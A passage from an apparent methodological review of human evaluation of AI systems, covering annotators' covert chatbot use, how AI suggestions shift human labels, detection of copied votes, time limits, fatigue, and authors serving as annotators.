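A worker wrongly accused of using AI can lose future work as well as payment. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected such work, 17 blocked the worker and seven withheld payment. Their most common grounds were an AI-like style and fast completion, but a fast worker may be experienced. Rejections also lower a worker's approval rate. Zhang and colleagues admitted only workers with a rate of at least 99%, so a worker with 1,000 tasks would be ineligible for a study like theirs after 11 rejections.

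Annotators accused of using AI may have no chance to respond. OpenAI's contractors who review others' work must not tell the annotator why they suspect AI use, because that would make future cases harder to find. The reason is understandable, but someone who writes in a formal style can't answer the suspicion without knowing what it is based on.

Organisers can avoid some of this harm by paying everyone regardless of suspicion, as Xu and Malkin did, and by calculating the results both with and without the doubtful answers. If the conclusion is the same, nobody has to decide who cheated. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend calculating both and fully disclosing the rules for exclusion.

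Monitoring also reduces participants' privacy. Xu and Malkin recorded keystrokes, mouse movements, pasted text and internet addresses, and told participants so in the consent form. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* is more restrictive. It has researchers record whether someone typed or pasted, but never capture sensitive information. Screen capture can hardly meet that standard, because a private message may appear on the screen.

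### From written answers to votes

The prevalence figures cannot be applied directly to preference evaluations, because nearly all the methods behind them rely on detecting AI-written text or pasting, and an annotator who only chooses between two responses does not write or paste anything. Prolific's authenticity checks likewise apply to free-text questions.

The incentive to use AI also differs between tasks. A person needs several minutes to write a 100-word summary of a medical abstract, which a chatbot can generate in seconds. A vote on two short answers takes one click, so an annotator in a hurry can save more time by guessing than by consulting a chatbot. A chatbot would save far more time if the annotator had to compare two long research reports, or two deliverables that take an hour to judge.

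Xu and Malkin found a hint that some people use AI for written answers and guess on other questions. Their survey included an easy multiple-choice question about a paragraph participants had just read. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Many of those who pasted in AI text had apparently picked an answer themselves without reading carefully. If people did this in an evaluation, their votes would be unreliable even though their explanations were fluent.

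The harm from a given rate of AI use depends on which responses the chatbot picks. Suppose careful annotators prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, but 9% of the votes come from a chatbot. If the chatbot also picks A 55% of the time, A's win rate does not change. If it always picks B, A's win rate falls to 0.91 × 55%, or about 50%, and A's lead disappears. AI use can also affect labels when annotators make the final decision themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that seeing a model's suggestions moved people's labels closer to the model's.

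## An experiment on what AI suggestions do to human labels

An annotator who reads a model's verdict and then decides alone may still choose the model's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured how often this happens. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans before collecting data. One of their hypotheses was that suggestions would make annotators faster.

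The figures below come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations, each consisting of one person's labels for one quote. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. These lower numbers match the design of seven groups of 50 people, with each person labelling 20 quotes. The higher numbers may include people from a pilot or replacements for those who did not finish.

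### The task and the seven groups

The quotes came from recorded community conversations. Those in New York covered COVID-19 and vaccination, and those in Boston covered problems in marginalised communities. Crowd workers from Prolific read excerpts of about 600 characters and ticked every label that applied. The New York list had 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for quotes in which relatives or friends influenced a health decision.

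Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. In each city, one group worked without suggestions. The other groups saw labels chosen by a model, shown as a list headed "Suggested tags", as the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted on the form.

Some of the AI's suggestions were doubtful. One New York speaker praised a local organisation for its children's activities and for helping people find jobs. The AI suggested the label "Employers", which was meant for workplaces that influenced a health decision, but the speaker had not mentioned any such decision.

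| Quotes | Suggestions | Average seconds per quote |
|---|---|---|
| New York | None | 54.3 |
| New York | GPT-4, list | 78.0 |
| New York | GPT-4, list marked as AI | 78.8 |
| New York | GPT-4, highlighted | 66.2 |
| New York | Llama 3.1, list | 91.1 |
| Boston | None | 72.2 |
| Boston | GPT-4, list | 84.4 |

Annotators given AI suggestions were slower in every group, possibly because they also had to rate the suggestions for each quote. There is no sign that the suggestions saved time.

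The New York annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. Overall, annotators failed 11.6% of checks on two test questions with clear answers. The failure rate did not differ significantly between groups, so the checks gave no evidence that suggestions improved understanding.

### Labels moved towards the model's

Schroeder and colleagues calculated how many of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes the annotators also chose. They repeated the calculation with stricter rules for when a label counted.

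| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Even the group that knew the labels came from AI adopted most of them. Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect, with an overlap of 65% under the three-vote rule.

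This shift could have changed what a researcher concluded about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, annotators found only four quotes in which people based a vaccine decision on data, making data one of the rarest motives, but they found 19 with GPT-4's list.

### A model scored against its own suggestions

Researchers often use human labels as an answer key for testing models. A common score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are in the key) with recall (the share of the key's labels that the model found).

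GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 and Llama 0.44 when scored against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. Both scores rose to 0.79 when the labels came from people who had seen that model's suggestions. The largest gain was GPT-4's on "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76, while on one label GPT-4 showed no gain.

The models' labels were the same in both tests, and only the answer key changed. Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotes and unassisted annotators apply it to 10, including six of the model's 20. F1 is 2 × 6 / (20 + 10) = 0.40. If annotators who see the model's choices apply the label to 18 quotes, including 16 of the model's 20, F1 rises to 2 × 16 / (20 + 18) = 0.84. Testing the model against the assisted annotators' labels is circular because its own choices influenced them.

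Some of the new labels may still have been correct. People choosing from 20 options per quote overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) found many such omissions at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators had labelled what short texts revealed about the speaker. When the researchers had a sample relabelled under clearer guidelines, the original labels had a precision above 0.9 for eight of nine traits, but recall was often only about 0.5. Recall was probably higher in the full collection, because the sample deliberately included many texts on which a model had disagreed with the original annotators.

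The New York experiment can't show whether the model's suggestions served as useful reminders or unduly influenced the annotators, because nobody established the correct labels independently. It does show that labels made with a model's suggestions are unsuitable for measuring how well that model agrees with people.

### How far the result supports a ban

The experiment supports a rule against showing annotators a model's verdict before they vote, especially when their votes will be used to score that model or to check an LLM judge. It supports a general ban on AI use less directly.

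The researchers showed the suggestions to everyone in a group. An annotator who breaks a ban on AI use has to consult a chatbot, and may do so only for difficult items. Someone who makes that effort may be more inclined to accept the answer. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the effect of secret AI use.

The task was also subjective, and people agreed only weakly to moderately on the labels even without AI. A suggestion probably has less influence when an annotator can check it, as with the date of the football final in the first section. Many preference evaluations are more like the labelling task, because they ask which of two acceptable answers is better.

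All the annotators were crowd workers. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that specialists, or people who know the community, might reject more of the suggestions. The experiment did not test how seeing a chatbot's opinion of a medical answer affects a physician.

### Why agreement does not reveal copying

Annotators who consult the same chatbot will probably agree more with each other, but a calculation shows that the increase can be too small to notice.

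Suppose any two careful annotators choose the same response on 70% of items, and each agrees with a certain model on 66%. These figures are close to those for GDPval's professionals and its automated grader. Now suppose that a share q of the annotators copies the model's vote. Two copiers always agree, a copier and a careful annotator agree 66% of the time, and two careful annotators agree 70% of the time. The expected agreement is:

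q² + 2q(1 − q) × 0.66 + (1 − q)² × 0.70

With 30% copiers, this is 0.09 + 0.277 + 0.343 = 0.71. The table also shows two other effects of copying.

| Share of annotators who copy | Agreement between annotators | Agreement between annotators and the model | Items on which at least two of three annotators copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 66.0% | 0% |
| 10% | 69.6% | 69.4% | 3% |
| 30% | 71.0% | 76.2% | 22% |
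| 50% | 75.5% | 83.0% | 50% |

As more annotators copy, agreement between them dips from 70% by less than half a percentage point, returns to 70% when about a fifth of them copy, and then rises. With 170 items, the median in Mei and colleagues' audit, the margin of error on 70% agreement is about 7 points either way, which is too large to detect the differences between the first three rows. Correcting for chance does not reveal the copying either. If annotators choose each response equally often, kappa rises from 0.40 with no copying to 0.51 when half of them copy.

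The third column shows a more serious problem. If the organisers use these votes to check the same model as an LLM judge, 30% copying raises its apparent agreement with people from 66% to 76%. The judge then seems to agree with people more than people agree with one another, although it has not improved.

Annotators who copy from chatbots may use different ones. If two copied votes match only 80% of the time, agreement between annotators is 69% when 30% of them copy and 70.5% when 50% do. Agreement no longer rises much with copying, but it doesn't reveal the copying either.

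Results from real data are similar. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human annotator at a time with a model. Agreement stayed statistically equivalent for film ratings, but they could not show this for political fact-checks.

### Finding copied votes without text or an answer key

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the votes and a model's answers to the same items. It tests whether an annotator's votes have information in common with other annotators' votes that the model's answers do not contain.

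For pairwise comparisons, the method works as follows:

1. The organisers have a model judge the items, or a sample of them.
2. They sort the items by the model's answer, so that all the items on which it chose Response 1 are in one group.
3. Within each group, they check how often an annotator's vote matches another annotator's vote on the same item.
4. They subtract how often it matches the other annotator's vote on a different item from the same group. The average difference is the annotator's score.

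Suppose the model chose Response 1 on 100 items, but Response 1 is really better on only 70 of them. Careful annotators pick the better response 90% of the time. Two of them match on 82% of these items but on only about 55% of pairs of different items, so each scores 0.82 − 0.55 = 0.27. An annotator who copies the model always votes for Response 1. This matches a careful annotator's vote 66% of the time whether or not the items are the same, so the copier scores 0. Two copiers also score 0 when compared with each other, because they match on every item and on every pair of different items.

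On longer scales, the organisers count two answers as a match if they occur together on the same item more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

#### The assumptions

Chatbots do not always give the same answer twice, so a copier's votes can differ from the ones the organisers got from their own model. The mathematical guarantees therefore depend on how much the copier's votes have in common with other people's after the organisers account for their model's answers.

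The strict version of the theory assumes that, once the organisers know their model's answer, a copier's chatbot answer adds almost no information about the truth and two copiers' chatbot answers are almost unrelated to each other. If both assumptions hold, the method works even against someone who judges an item carefully and then blends that judgment with a chatbot's. But when Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models, neither assumption generally held, because separate answers from the same model remained related.

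A weaker assumption is enough against people who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest. It is that two careful people's labels have more information in common than two chatbots' labels do, or a chatbot's and a person's, after accounting for the organisers' model. This held when the organisers used the same model as the copiers, except for GPT-4 on preference data, where two runs of the model had slightly more information in common than two people did.

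The method also assumes that human judgment is the standard. If a model is much better than the annotators, any agreement among the annotators that its answers don't explain may come from shared mistakes, which the method would reward.

#### The tests

Real datasets do not record who cheated, so the researchers simulated cheaters. They replaced some annotators' labels with a model's answers, some with random votes, and some with votes that nearly always matched the most common answer. In one of their datasets, annotators from Prolific made 10,461 comparisons of model responses.

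They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheater. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the preference data, with GPT-4 as the source of the copied votes, the method's average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for four alternatives. Ranking annotators by plain agreement gave 0.65. On three sets of labels for hateful, offensive and toxic comments, the new method had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94.

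The new method did worse than an older statistical one when the cheaters on the preference data copied GPT-3.5. The older method, which estimates each annotator's error rate, reached 0.96, against 0.91 for the new one. Weaker models' votes are easier to recognise as outliers.

In the simulations, at most 20% of annotators copied a model, so most copiers' votes were compared with honest ones. This may be why the method worked on GPT-4's preference votes despite the failed assumption. It might do much worse where most annotators copy, which could happen on Mechanical Turk if the highest estimates in the previous section are right. The tested models are also several generations old, so organisers would need to recheck the assumptions for current ones.

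An AUC of 0.85 is too low to justify dismissing anyone. Some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult items or had also cheated. The scores are more useful for choosing whose work to review, or for recalculating a result without the most doubtful votes. In the preference data, annotators judged an average of about 180 items each, and scores based on a few dozen would be less certain.

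### When AI help finds errors

Under a strict ban on AI use, people may miss errors that AI could point out. This is most likely with long or technical responses, where checking one claim can take hours.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, hired PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics from their own fields. The researchers also hid test claims with known answers in the set, and most of these test claims had been altered to contain an error. Working without AI, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The specialists then reviewed challenges from AI agents, which disputed the recorded labels and supplied evidence. After four rounds, accuracy was 90.9%. Part of the gain may have come from rechecking the claims rather than from the AI's help.

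Crowd workers can benefit too, depending on what they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people fact-checked sentences from Gemini's responses. On the 280 sentences an AI fact-checker was least certain about, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw the AI's search results and quotations from sources, but not its verdict. This help raised accuracy on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not measurably lower it on the others.

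Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. People did better when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy was highest, at 91.3%, when the AI labeled the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people who saw its evidence decided the other 280. In a later round, with annotators who had more practice, showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

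Evidence from legal work also favours some assistance. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24 to 34%. The reviewers checked whether court filings met set requirements, which is a more clear-cut task than choosing the better of two responses.

A study covering a wider range of tasks had less encouraging results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and AI agents' plans that might be unsafe. One form of AI help offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other divided the task into parts and filled in the answers the model was confident about. The table shows how often the majority of three people was right.

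| Items | Three possible answers: unaided | Three possible answers: with AI | Divided task: unaided | Divided task: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Those the model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors, which is the main reason to have people check a model. The comparison was not randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop in corrections. The effects also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by over 30 points on a test of bias and fairness, but the three possible answers lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions, for which the assistant could not search the web.

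In both studies of crowd workers, AI help was most harmful when it gave workers an answer to accept. Jain and colleagues got better results by giving people evidence they still had to interpret.

### An independent vote first

Organisers can keep some of the benefits of AI by asking annotators for an independent judgment before showing them AI input. At Duolingo, Gao and colleagues had annotators label the texts before seeing a model's output, and cited the New York experiment as a reason. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Huang and colleagues also began with independent labels, and saved each version of the labels with the reasons for it.

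For pairwise comparisons, the annotator would vote and give a short reason, and the software would lock that vote. The annotator would then see an AI critique of both responses, preferably one that cites sources and gives no verdict, and could vote again. The organisers would store both votes, the critique and the name of the model that wrote it.

Keeping the votes from before and after annotators read the AI critiques shows what the critiques changed. Suppose annotators are right on 70 of 100 factual items at first and on 80 afterward. They may have corrected 10 errors and made no new ones, or corrected 20 and abandoned 10 right answers. The final score is the same, but in the second case the critiques also misled annotators on a seventh of the items they had first got right.

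Evaluators should use the first vote to calculate agreement between people and to check an LLM judge, since the critique could make either look better than it is. The second vote may be a better basis for claims about accuracy, provided the critique did not come from one of the models being compared. In a preference evaluation, the second vote measures what people prefer after reading an AI's objections, which may differ from what ordinary users prefer.

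The evidence for this order is still indirect. Shi and colleagues recommend testing it because earlier research found that people rely less on AI advice when they must decide before seeing it. None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to see the same AI input before or after their first vote on a model's response. Annotators may also defend their first vote out of pride, or vote carelessly because they know help is coming.

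Voting twice takes longer, though organisers could limit the second vote to items where the critique identifies a specific error. They would still need to ban AI use during the first vote, because that vote is independent only if the annotator has not already asked a chatbot.

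## Time rules: physicians comparing clinical AI tools

An annotator who obeys a ban on AI can still vote without reading the responses. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by discarding every rating that a physician submitted in under 10 seconds.

The 149 physicians practised in 36 US states and judged answers to questions from their own specialties. The 620 questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. In each comparison, a physician saw answers from two of four systems: OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). Software randomly chose the pair and its left-right order, and hid the systems' names. The physician then chose the better answer, or called the two about equal, on accuracy, clinical utility,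 source quality, verifiability and completeness. This produced 1,156 comparisons, plus 389 on questions from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark.

The main measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, for example, OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of their comparisons and lost 14.7%, a win difference of about 30 points. The main analysis used only the roughly two-thirds of physicians who saw answers without citations, and averaged each system's win difference over its three rivals. OpenEvidence's average was 24.7 points on accuracy and 38.8 on source quality. On accuracy, GPT-5.5 averaged −21.1 points and the other two models were close to zero.

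OpenEvidence had a stake in this result. It emailed and paid the physicians and ran the survey. But none of the paper's authors worked for the company, and they analysed the votes without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 22.6 points.

### What the 10-second rule removed

The rule removed 18 ratings, and Feng and colleagues do not report the result with those ratings restored. OpenEvidence appeared in 742 comparisons, of which roughly 500 probably belong to the main analysis. In the worst case for OpenEvidence, where all 18 discarded ratings belonged there too and went against it, its lead on accuracy would fall from 24.7 points to about 20. If the 18 were random clicks that cancelled out, it would fall to about 24.

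The rule removed so little because 10 seconds is a very short minimum. The paper reproduces one pair of answers, on yearly blood tests after weight-loss surgery, which total about 600 words. At 240 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, they take 2.5 minutes to read. Ten seconds is enough for 40 words, so the rule excludes only people who did not read the answers. Someone who reads only the first sentence of each answer and votes after 20 seconds passes.

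The median rating took 127 seconds, enough to read about 500 words but with no time left for the five judgments. If the reproduced pair is typical, at least half of the ratings came from physicians who skimmed or skipped part of the text. A specialist who already knows the answer can look for it, so skimming isn't necessarily careless, but it makes the votes weaker evidence about errors deep in an answer.

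### Minimums, maximums and completion windows

Organisers can limit time in three ways, and a protocol that mentions only "time limits" leaves readers to guess which one applied.

| Rule | What it guards against | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per item | Votes cast without reading | Honest quick votes, when one response is plainly worse |
| Maximum time per item or session | Fatigue, interruptions and high costs | Careful checking of claims |
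| Completion window for the whole job | Changes in facts, instructions or annotators' standards during the study | Care, if annotators rush to meet the deadline, and the participation of busy experts |

A sensible minimum time depends on the length of the items. Ten seconds might suit two one-line answers, but it would be meaningless for GDPval, where a comparison took over an hour. Organisers could instead set a minimum proportional to the word count. At a skimming speed of 600 words a minute, the two answers about blood tests would need at least a minute. This would catch more careless votes, but also more honest ones from fast readers. Annotators could still get around either a fixed or a proportional minimum by waiting before they click.

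Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) encouraged the 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation or an hour on a set of three. The lawyers judged legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The median comparison took just under two minutes, so the limit probably affected few votes.

The time rule was also only advice. The clock ran for more than 30 minutes in 56 evaluations, including one in which it ran for 54 hours. Yang and colleagues excluded these evaluations when they calculated working time but kept the judgments. This is reasonable, because an evaluator who took a phone call or left the page open overnight may still have judged carefully.

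Interruptions can also make an average time misleading. In the physicians' study, the mean was 291.5 seconds, more than twice the median, and the standard deviation was 1,641.8 seconds. A single page left open for about 15 hours would produce a standard deviation that large. Feng and colleagues do not state a maximum time.

### Does taking longer improve a vote?

Votes that take longer are not reliably better. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people from Prolific read pairs of chatbot answers. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, and three people judged each pair. Annotators who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word (about 180 words a minute) compared with 315 (about 190). Using the mouse probably slowed everyone down.

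The most likely explanation is that hard choices take longer and also lead to more disagreement. Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often, while those who reread a section agreed more often. A long annotation time can therefore reflect either indecision or careful reading.

The recordings also showed that annotators often decided before reaching the end of an answer and skipped more of the answer they rejected. The share of words they covered made almost no difference to agreement, but annotators who all skip the last paragraph will all miss an error in it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of the responses, which would test reading more directly than a time rule does.

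Annotators who skim may also judge by length. In the lawyers' original comparisons, the document written to the higher standard was almost always the longer one, and the lawyers chose it about two-thirds of the time. Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker document in some pairs with a new version longer than the better document. When twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs, they chose the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

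Part of this drop may be justified, since the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis. The physicians' votes followed a similar pattern, with all four systems doing better on accuracy when their answer was the longer of the two. OpenEvidence still led by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter.

Neither study assigned annotators to different time limits, so neither can show that more time would have reduced the effect of length. *HumanVQA* did vary time, but its participants answered questions about images, which they saw either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked. Unlimited viewing raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat people who glimpsed the image before they saw the question, but only six beat people who knew the question first and had unlimited time. Eighty milliseconds is far shorter than any deadline for reading text,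 so organisers cannot use the experiment to work out how many minutes a comparison needs.

There is also a case against using the same cut-off for everyone, because people work at different speeds. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response time to estimate how strongly an annotator prefers one response, and compares each annotator's times only with that person's other times. The paper reports that this adjustment made little difference to the method's performance, but a fixed minimum could still penalize fast, careful readers.

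### Fatigue over long sessions

The physicians completed about 10 comparisons each on average, including those from HealthBench. At two minutes per comparison, that is roughly 20 minutes of work, so they had little time to tire. Annotators in other studies worked much longer. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators each judged an average of 90 pieces of feedback on stories, with a median of 82.3 seconds per piece, or about two hours in total.

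There is little direct evidence of fatigue among people who judge model responses. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) surveyed seven annotators after they had evaluated AI-written stories. Four reported no fatigue. Of the other three, one said fatigue would have changed their annotations and two said "maybe". Their pace stayed stable, but seven people's impressions of their own work cannot show whether their judgments got worse.

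The most detailed evidence comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), in which three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks, and their agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

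In later batches, two of the students also gave the same label several times in a row more often, as people might when they stop thinking about each tweet. All this looks like fatigue, but the students may instead have been distracted by university deadlines and tests, which coincided with the later batches.

Speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off, so a minimum time per item would probably have missed the problem. Organisers can instead watch for long runs of the same answer, at least when software shuffles the order of the responses. If the better response is equally likely to appear on either side, a careful annotator is unlikely to choose the left one 15 times in a row.

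### Consistency with one's own earlier votes

Repeating some items tests whether annotators judge consistently. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who returned after three days preferred the same response as before in 68% of comparisons. We would expect this rate if ties were impossible and each vote independently matched the annotator's settled preference 80% of the time, because two votes by the same person would then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. Two people with identical preferences would also agree on only 68%, so frequent disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that annotators' preferences differ.

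The researchers responded by testing their model only on comparisons in which participants had called one response "much better", because those votes were more stable. This makes the test less noisy but also easier, since it leaves out the close calls.

The same person can also score nearly identical exchanges very differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched for such cases in PRISM, a 2024 collection of ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator three times saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting, and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100.

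Carelessness cannot explain all of the inconsistencies, because they also appeared among annotators who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion about a bland greeting and give a number only because they have to enter one. More time would not help in such cases.

People can be much more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than quality because annotators don't have to decide what matters most in an answer.

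Ghafouri and colleagues recommend including a small set of repeated items. This would also help organisers choose time rules. If annotators reverse their own votes more often in the second hour than in the first, the sessions are too long.

### The completion window

The questions in the physicians' study dated from June 7 to 14, 2026. The OpenEvidence answers came from the version available on June 15, and the company emailed physicians between June 16 and 21. The paper gives no deadline for the ratings.

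A short window reduces the risk that conditions change between votes. Medical guidelines change, so an answer that is correct when one physician judges it may be out of date when another does. Organisers may also clarify the instructions halfway through a study, so that early and late voters answer different questions. Annotators' standards can also shift, as those of Chatbot Arena's visitors did between 2023 and 2024.

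To control for model updates, however, storing the answers matters more than setting a time window. Feng and colleagues collected the answers in advance, so a later update could not change what the physicians saw. A window is more useful when annotators chat with a live system, which the developer may update during the study.

The tweet study offers the closest evidence on timing. The three students' kappa was 0.98 when they all labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, 0.80 when their labels were up to a day apart, and 0.65 when the gap was longer. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend a set time window for each batch.

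These figures do not show that a time window would raise agreement. The widely spaced labels came mostly from the later batches, when the students also had more university work and repeated themselves more. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute of one another may have been sitting together and could have talked, although they could not see one another's labels in the software.

A deadline may also make everyone's judgment worse in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions can shift what annotators prefer. If the conditions affect all annotators alike, adding annotators does not cancel the error. This hypothesis has no results so far and would be hard to check in existing data, which usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task.

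A short window also affects who takes part. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. Physicians with a free half-hour that week may differ from their busier colleagues, although a longer window might not have added many participants.

No study described here has isolated the effect of a completion window on preference judgments. A direct test would randomly give annotators either one week or six weeks to judge the same stored responses, with some items repeated. If the one-week group spent less time per item and reversed more of its own votes on repeated items, the shorter window would be making judgments worse. Until then, the case for a particular number of days rests on how quickly the facts and systems change.

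### What to record

Most studies do not report any time rules. The *HumanVQA* audit found a stated time limit for only one of 49 human baselines, the one for MMLongBench-Doc, a test of understanding long documents. Another 28 of the 101 reports gave a human score but not the number of people it was based on. The audit treats the missing time limits as a gap in documentation rather than proof of careless work, since the researchers may have controlled time without reporting it.

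A useful record should include any minimum and maximum time limits, the dates of the first and last votes, and whether the software enforced each limit or the instructions only suggested it. It should also give the median time per item and a measure of spread, such as the interquartile range, that isn't distorted if an annotator leaves a browser tab open. The typical response length should be reported too, because two minutes is ample for 100 words but too short for 2,000.

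Organisers should set the rules for excluding votes before they see the data, then report how many votes each rule removed and what the result would be without that rule. A researcher who compares cut-offs of 10, 30 and 60 seconds after the votes are in can choose the one that makes a favoured system look best.

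## Authors as annotators

A researcher who favours one system has even more influence over the result when they also judge the responses. Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' audit that gave their annotators' background, 13% used authors as annotators. *LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) let three co-authors vote alongside ten other people, whereas *DramaGrow* (Zhang and Su, 2026) excluded authors from voting.

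### Two protocols

Li and colleagues studied what could happen if language models both wrote and reviewed scientific papers. For each of 100 real submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, their software wrote a paper from the same keywords. Three language models then reviewed all the papers, and each gave the AI-written ones higher average scores.

To check whether people agreed, the researchers selected the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. Two annotators judged each pair. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of the judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties. The study first appeared in October 2025, but these figures come from a later version that used newer models as reviewers.

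Zhang and Su tested LLM judges on AI-written Chinese dramas, using human votes as the answer key. Their five annotators, two of whom had professional experience in drama, each judged the same 96 pairs of scripts or excerpts. In 66 pairs, different language models had written the two versions. In the other 30, the researchers had damaged one version, for example by swapping lines between characters.

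| | Li and colleagues | Zhang and Su |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 13, including 3 co-authors | 5, none an author |
| Pairs | 15 | 96 |
| Judgments | 30 | 480 |
| What the researchers hid | Whether a person or AI wrote each paper | Which model wrote each script, and any deliberate damage |
| Agreement | Kappa of about 0.52 | Fleiss' kappa of 0.558 |

Both designs prevent annotators from choosing based on a name alone. Li and colleagues also removed figures, references and appendices that might have revealed the source, but acknowledge that this may have made some papers, especially the human-written ones, look incomplete.

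Excluding authors from the panel guards against the influence of knowledge that blinding cannot remove. Zhang and Su chose the damage themselves and would probably have recognised it. They also wrote a detailed scoring guide for some of the LLM judges, and if they had voted according to it, those judges would have looked more accurate. On a later set of 114 pairs, a judge with the structured guide matched the panel 53.8% of the time, compared with 55.3% for one without, so the panel's votes did not make the authors' work look better.

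Zhang and Su describe all five annotators as non-authors, but the ethics statement mentions "compensation or authorship arranged before participation" without specifying who received which. This leaves some doubt about the annotators' independence, because a promise of authorship, even on a later paper, would give an annotator a stake in the project.

### How much three co-authors could matter

Li and colleagues do not report the co-authors' votes separately. Their percentages correspond to 17 votes for the human-written paper, 10 for the AI-written one and three ties. If the 13 annotators shared the work equally, the co-authors cast about seven of the 30 votes. In the worst case, all seven went to the human-written paper, and the other annotators split 10 to 10, with three ties.

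A tie would still support the finding that people do not share the language models' preference for AI-written papers, but it would not support the claim that people prefer the human-written ones. That claim is weak even with every vote included, because a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about 25% of the time if annotators had no preference and voted independently.

The two kappas cannot show which panel was less biased, mainly because a bias that annotators share raises kappa. The sample was also small. Given these vote shares, a kappa of 0.52 corresponds to agreement on 11 of the 15 pairs. One more agreement would have raised it to about 0.64, and one fewer would have lowered it to about 0.40. The tasks differed too, and research papers may be harder or easier to compare than drama scripts.

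### How authorship can distort a judgment

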